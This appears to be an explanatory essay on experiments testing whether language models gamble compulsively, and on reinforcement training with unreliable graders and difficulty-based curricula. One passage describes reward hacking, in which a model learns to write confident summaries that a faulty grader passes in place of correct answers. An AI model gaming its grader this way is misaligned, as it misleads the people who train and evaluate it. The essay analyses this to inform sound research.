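Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on three models, with the same maximum bet in both kinds of game. With a maximum of $70, Gemini-2.5-Flash went bankrupt in 20% of games when every bet was $70, and in 62% when it could choose how much to bet. It bet less per round when it could choose, an average of $48 compared with $64.50, but played about twice as many rounds.

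A further experiment on LLaMA varied how much control the model had over its bets. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when the bet was always $70, in 5% when it chose a bet once at the start, and in 85% when it could change its bet every round. After a first loss, it always bet again when it could change its bet, but only 18% of the time when the bet was fixed at $70. The researchers conclude that the bankruptcies came from betting again after losses rather than from large bets.

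This may simply be because choosing the bet makes it easier to keep playing, and anyone who keeps playing a losing machine long enough will go broke. After losing $70, a player with a fixed bet has $30 left and would have to bet all of it on the next spin. A player who can choose may bet $5 instead.

### Measuring irrationality

The 2025 version of the paper combined three measures into an *irrationality index*:

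index = 0.4 × average share of the balance bet + 0.3 × share of losses followed by a larger bet + 0.3 × share of bets that use at least half the balance

Suppose a model bets $10 of its $100, then $20 of the remaining $90, then its last $70, and loses every time. It bet an average of 44% of its balance, raised its bet after both losses that left it money to bet, and made one very large bet out of three. Together, these give it an index of 0.58.

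Across the 32 prompts, the correlation between the index and bankruptcy ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 in the four models tested at that time. But 70% of the index measures how much of its balance the model bets, and betting a large share makes bankruptcy more likely whatever the reason. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of anything like addiction. The latest version analyses the three measures separately.

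Raising bets after losses is a recognized symptom of gambling disorder. The four models did this after 7% to 10% of losing streaks, but they raised their bets after 14.5% to 22% of winning streaks, depending on the streak's length. A player who always bets a tenth of her balance would also bet more after a win and less after a loss, even though she isn't chasing wins or losses.

Large bets can be sensible if the model has a target. Suppose the goal is to turn $100 into $300. Betting everything on one spin succeeds 30% of the time, while betting $10 at a time succeeds only about 8% of the time, because it takes many more spins and each one loses money on average. If only the target matters, the model should bet everything, although it will go bankrupt in 70% of games. If the goal is to maximize its expected balance, it should not play at all.

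### Prompts, imitation, arithmetic or a drive

The researchers built the prompts by adding up to five elements to a basic description of the game: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximize the reward, a hint at hidden patterns, the size of the payout, and the chance of winning. In the four models they analysed this way, the bankruptcy rate when models chose their own bets rose from 11.5% with none of the additions to 59% with all five. The instructions to set a target and to maximize the reward had the largest effects.

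With the basic prompt alone, the two GPT models never went bankrupt at any of the four maximum bets in the matched comparison, so it is hard to attribute their losses under other prompts to a general urge to gamble. "Maximize your reward" may also suggest that the user wants the model to play, since someone who wanted it to stop would have little reason to set up the game.

Targets had effects beyond larger bets. In a second task, models chose among investments that also lost 10% on average, and the instruction to set a target raised bankruptcy from 16% to 50% in GPT-4o-mini and from 21% to 42% in Claude-3.5-Haiku. Under a strict rule for counting targets, the four commercial models raised their targets during play in 37% of games when the prompt asked for one, and almost never when it didn't. A target that rises as the player nears it gives her no reason to stop, but a tendency to set such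 targets is different from a liking for unpredictable wins.

Imitation could explain much of this too. The models learned from human writing, which includes many stories of gamblers who try to win back their losses. They sometimes wrote that they needed to recover what they had lost. Gemini-2.5-Flash went bankrupt in 21% of games when the researchers added an example of cautious play to the prompt, and in 52% when the example had rising bets. The other two commercial models showed no clear effect. The example with rising bets also contained an error that made it look more profitable, so copying may explain only part of Gemini's response.

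In the investment task, LLaMA's options included exact copies of the one-in-ten machine and of the machine that pays 1.8 times the stake half the time. When LLaMA could choose its bets, it took the safe exit in about 90% of games, although it had gone bankrupt in 72% of similar games at the "casino". If the change of name caused this difference, that would suggest LLaMA's betting didn't come from an urge to gamble. But the cause may instead be that the investment task had lower maximum bets and listed the safe exit among the options.

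The models may also have failed to do the arithmetic, or to act on it. Multiplying the payout by the chance of winning shows that each dollar bet returns 90 cents on average. Among prompts with the same number of additions, bankruptcy was somewhat less common when the prompt stated both figures, for example 28% instead of 36% with three additions. Bankruptcy fell much more when the prompt explained that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. With chosen bets, it fell from 32% to 2% in Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 15% to 0% in Gemma and from 82% to 47% in LLaMA.

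The 47% for LLaMA-3.1-8B is the best evidence for something like a drive, because the model kept playing after being told not to expect a profit. But it is a small model, and it may just be bad at following advice that conflicts with the rest of its prompt.

Lee and colleagues also examined the internal activity of LLaMA and Gemma, whose weights are public. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which re-expresses a model's activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. After the researchers removed the effects of the current balance and round number, these features explained 17% of the remaining variation in the share of its balance that Gemma bet on the slot machine, and 11% for LLaMA. But pushing the activity in the direction that best predicted the bet didn't change the bet.

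They then subtracted a model's average activity when it bet cautiously from its average activity when it bet boldly. Adding this difference raised the bets, and removing it lowered them by about 4% of the balance in Gemma and 5% in LLaMA. In Gemma, a difference taken from one game often worked in another, but only seven of ten combinations behaved as predicted, and the researchers had set the requirement at eight in advance.

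The internal evidence in the 2025 version doesn't show that the models do more than mimic their training data, although that version took it as a sign that they do. A model that imitates a reckless gambler also needs internal activity that makes it bet recklessly. To show a drive, researchers would need to find that the same activity makes a model give up something else to keep gambling, whatever instructions are in the prompt.

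Models' statements about their motives don't help much either. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 played three kinds of slot machine while acting as different people. The persona affected how it played, but the emotions it reported did not reliably explain its bets. On one of the machines, the chance of winning rose by five percentage points after each loss, so a losing streak did make a win more likely. A model that increases its bets there may be reasoning well, even if its explanation sounds like the gambler's fallacy.

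### Do newer models gamble?

All six of Lee's models date from 2024 or 2025, and most are small. Experiments with simpler gambles suggest that newer models are much better at turning down bad bets. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models chose a gamble worth less on average than a sure alternative. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models that went bankrupt at the slot machine, chose the gamble 53.6% of the time, compared with 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.6% for GPT-5.2. This fits the explanation that GPT-4o-mini calculates badly or doesn't use the result.

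Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed number of tokens, and found the guaranteed amount at which each model switched. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens, although the gamble was worth 10 on average. GPT-5.6 switched at about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk neutral in their test. The researchers think newer models are steadier because these models more often calculate the average payoff and choose the option with the higher one. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as it was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose.

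Another comparison seems to show the opposite. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o to avoid a certain loss, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4. But if the older models were too cautious, gambling more often could also bring a model closer to risk neutrality. A risk-neutral model given the odds should turn down every spin on a slot machine that loses money on average.

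These are single choices with stated odds. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated betting, where models had to work out the odds themselves. The models received years of football data and bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with instructions to grow their money as much as possible. Every model lost money on average, and the best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. Several models lost everything in some runs, and only 3 of 25 runs made a profit.

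The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly rule, which gives the share of one's money to bet for the fastest long-term growth:

share = [rp − (1 − p)] / r

where p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per unit bet. For the slot machine in Lee's experiment, p is 0.3 and r is 2, so the share is −0.05 and the player should bet nothing. A player who thinks the chance is 0.4 gets a share of 0.10 and bets $10 of her $100. A modest error in estimating the odds is therefore enough to make a careful player bet on a losing game.

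The rules required the models to place at least one bet on each of the 120 matchdays, but they could bet as little as a penny. Losing a penny every matchday would have cost £1.20, or about 0.5% of the £220 each model started with. They lost much more because they bet on advantages they didn't have, and Grady and colleagues found that the models adapted poorly when their strategies failed. This resembles overconfidence more than a taste for gambling, since their instructions gave them a reason to look for profitable bets.

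Losses also don't generally make models reckless. In the poker games in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), most models became more cautious as their chips ran low, while Gemini hardly changed. A model with a general tendency to chase losses should have taken more risks.

### A grader that tosses a coin

Reinforcement training does change a model's weights, so unpredictable rewards could have lasting effects there. In a common method for teaching mathematics and programming, *group relative policy optimization*, the model writes several answers to the same problem. A grader gives each one a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and the training program then scores each answer:

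score = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The group average is used as the expected reward, so the score is a reward prediction error, rescaled by the spread of the rewards. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Suppose a faulty grader tosses a fair coin for each of eight answers, and four pass. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the four that passed score +1 and the others −1. The grader tosses again each time the model returns to the problem. All eight answers get the same reward on fewer than 1% of visits, so the scores are almost always non-zero, however much the model practices.

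But the scores are unrelated to quality. Any answer is as likely to score +1 as −1, so the changes to the weights should roughly cancel over many visits, like a reward learner's errors at a slot machine. If the grader is only partly unreliable, how strongly the model learns to prefer right answers depends on how much more often the grader passes them than wrong ones. A grader that passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones gives right answers an average advantage of 0.8, while the coin-toss grader gives them none.

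A faulty grader does more damage when its mistakes follow a pattern than when it grades by coin toss, because the model can learn the pattern. If the grader passes any answer that ends with a confident summary, the model can learn to write confident summaries instead of correct answers, which is a true exploit of a reward learner.

### Curricula that look for uncertainty

The coin-toss grader causes more trouble if a *curriculum*, a rule for choosing training problems, keeps selecting the problems it grades. Engineers want to avoid problems that the model always or never solves, because every answer then gets the same reward and every score is zero. Many curricula therefore pick problems by p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that pass. For a pass-or-fail reward, this is also the variance of a random win.

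| Passes out of 8 | Score for a pass | Score for a failure | p(1 − p) | Average size of score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

*LearnAlign* (2025) gives an intuitive reason for the formula p(1 − p). Learning needs both examples of correct answers, which the model sees at the success rate p, and room to improve, which 1 − p measures. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that the learning signal is strongest near a 50% success rate. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) also uses p(1 − p) to select questions, but notes that the proof that this maximizes expected improvement needs strong assumptions about a very simplified setting.

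Other curricula use different measures but get much the same result. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) estimates the "learning gain" from a category of problems by the average size of the scores, ignoring their signs. This estimate also peaks when half the answers pass. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) uses this to explain why methods based on variance, medium difficulty or information gain often choose similar problems.

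All these measures give a coin-toss problem the highest possible rating. A genuine problem that the model solves half the time gets the same rating at first, but its rating falls as the model improves. Suppose a collection has 90 genuine problems and 10 coin-toss problems, and the curriculum picks them in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on a problem. When p is 50% for every genuine problem, 10% of training goes to coin tosses. That share rises to 37% when p is 95% for the genuine problems, and to 74% when it is 99%.

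The curriculum therefore behaves like an agent in front of a noisy television, although nothing in the model itself seeks out the noise. Ignoring the signs of the scores is a mistake like the one Schmidhuber's averaging was meant to prevent, because the scores for a coin-toss problem average zero but their absolute values have a positive average.

Smaller errors have a milder form of this effect. If a grader wrongly reverses 10% of its verdicts, a problem the model always solves still has a p of 0.9 and a rating of 0.09, so the curriculum never quite drops it. Graders that compare a number with a known answer may rarely make such mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) points out that these curricula assume pass-or-fail, verifiable rewards, whereas instructions such as "write a tactful letter" need a grader that applies a list of criteria. Such a grader could easily give the same letter different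 marks.

### What random rewards did to models

Training a language model on random rewards can, surprisingly, improve its accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 21.4 percentage points on a set of problems called MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025, and the Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

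Researchers disagree about the cause. One possibility is *clipping*, a rule that limits how far a single update can change the model. Suppose an update can multiply the probability of a word by at most 1.2. A word with a probability of 0.05 can then rise only to 0.06, while a word with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because no probability can exceed 1. Updates based on random rewards could therefore favour what the model already tends to write. For Qwen, this includes working through problems in the style of computer code, which may help it find the right answer. Other researchers calculate that this bias is too small to matter, and also report gains in models outside the Qwen family.

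Another possible explanation is memorization. When researchers showed Qwen the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Qwen had probably seen many of the problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation with newly generated calculations that Qwen could not have memorized. On these, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced little or unstable change, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

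*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further, tracing the memorized answers to particular layers of the model. But it counts every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorized, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from memory. The experiment with new calculations is better evidence, because the model couldn't have memorized the answers.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the effect of random rewards depended on both the model and the prompt. Two starting models changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. The researchers also trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random symbols, with or without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the results differed sharply. They suggest that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour that a model already has, and that some random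 updates then strengthen it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that in other experiments random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes damaged it.

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about which answers are right, so any lasting improvement must come from what the model had already learned or from how the training program handles its updates.

### Would measured progress avoid the trap?

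A curriculum could instead choose problems on which the model's success rate is rising. It should then stop choosing coin-toss problems, where the success rate stays at 50% on average, just as a progress seeker should lose interest in a slot machine. This prediction comes from arithmetic, not an experiment, and it depends on measuring progress well.

With eight answers per visit, the difference in success rate between two visits to a coin-toss problem has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Out of 100 such problems, about four will appear to improve by 50 points or more, and a curriculum that picks the problems with the fastest improvement would often choose them. Using 80 answers per visit reduces the standard deviation to 8 points but requires ten times as many answers. Rating problems by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, requires only one visit.

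Measuring progress on a separate test would avoid the coin-toss grader, but it could also be misleading. If a curriculum had used MATH-500 to measure Qwen's progress, random rewards would have appeared to produce an improvement of 21 points. The engineer would need to use test problems that the model could not have seen, and compare the gain with the gain from training on random rewards.

An easier safeguard is to grade the same answer twice. A coin-toss grader will give different grades half the time, while a reliable one will not, so the engineer can subtract the variation that comes from grading before choosing a problem. *p1* (2026) provides some evidence for separating sources of variation in this way. It improves the instructions given to a model without changing the model's weights, and it separates the variation in reward between different instructions from the variation between repeated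 answers to the same instructions. Across ten competition problems, the training reward improved more where the instructions made more difference.
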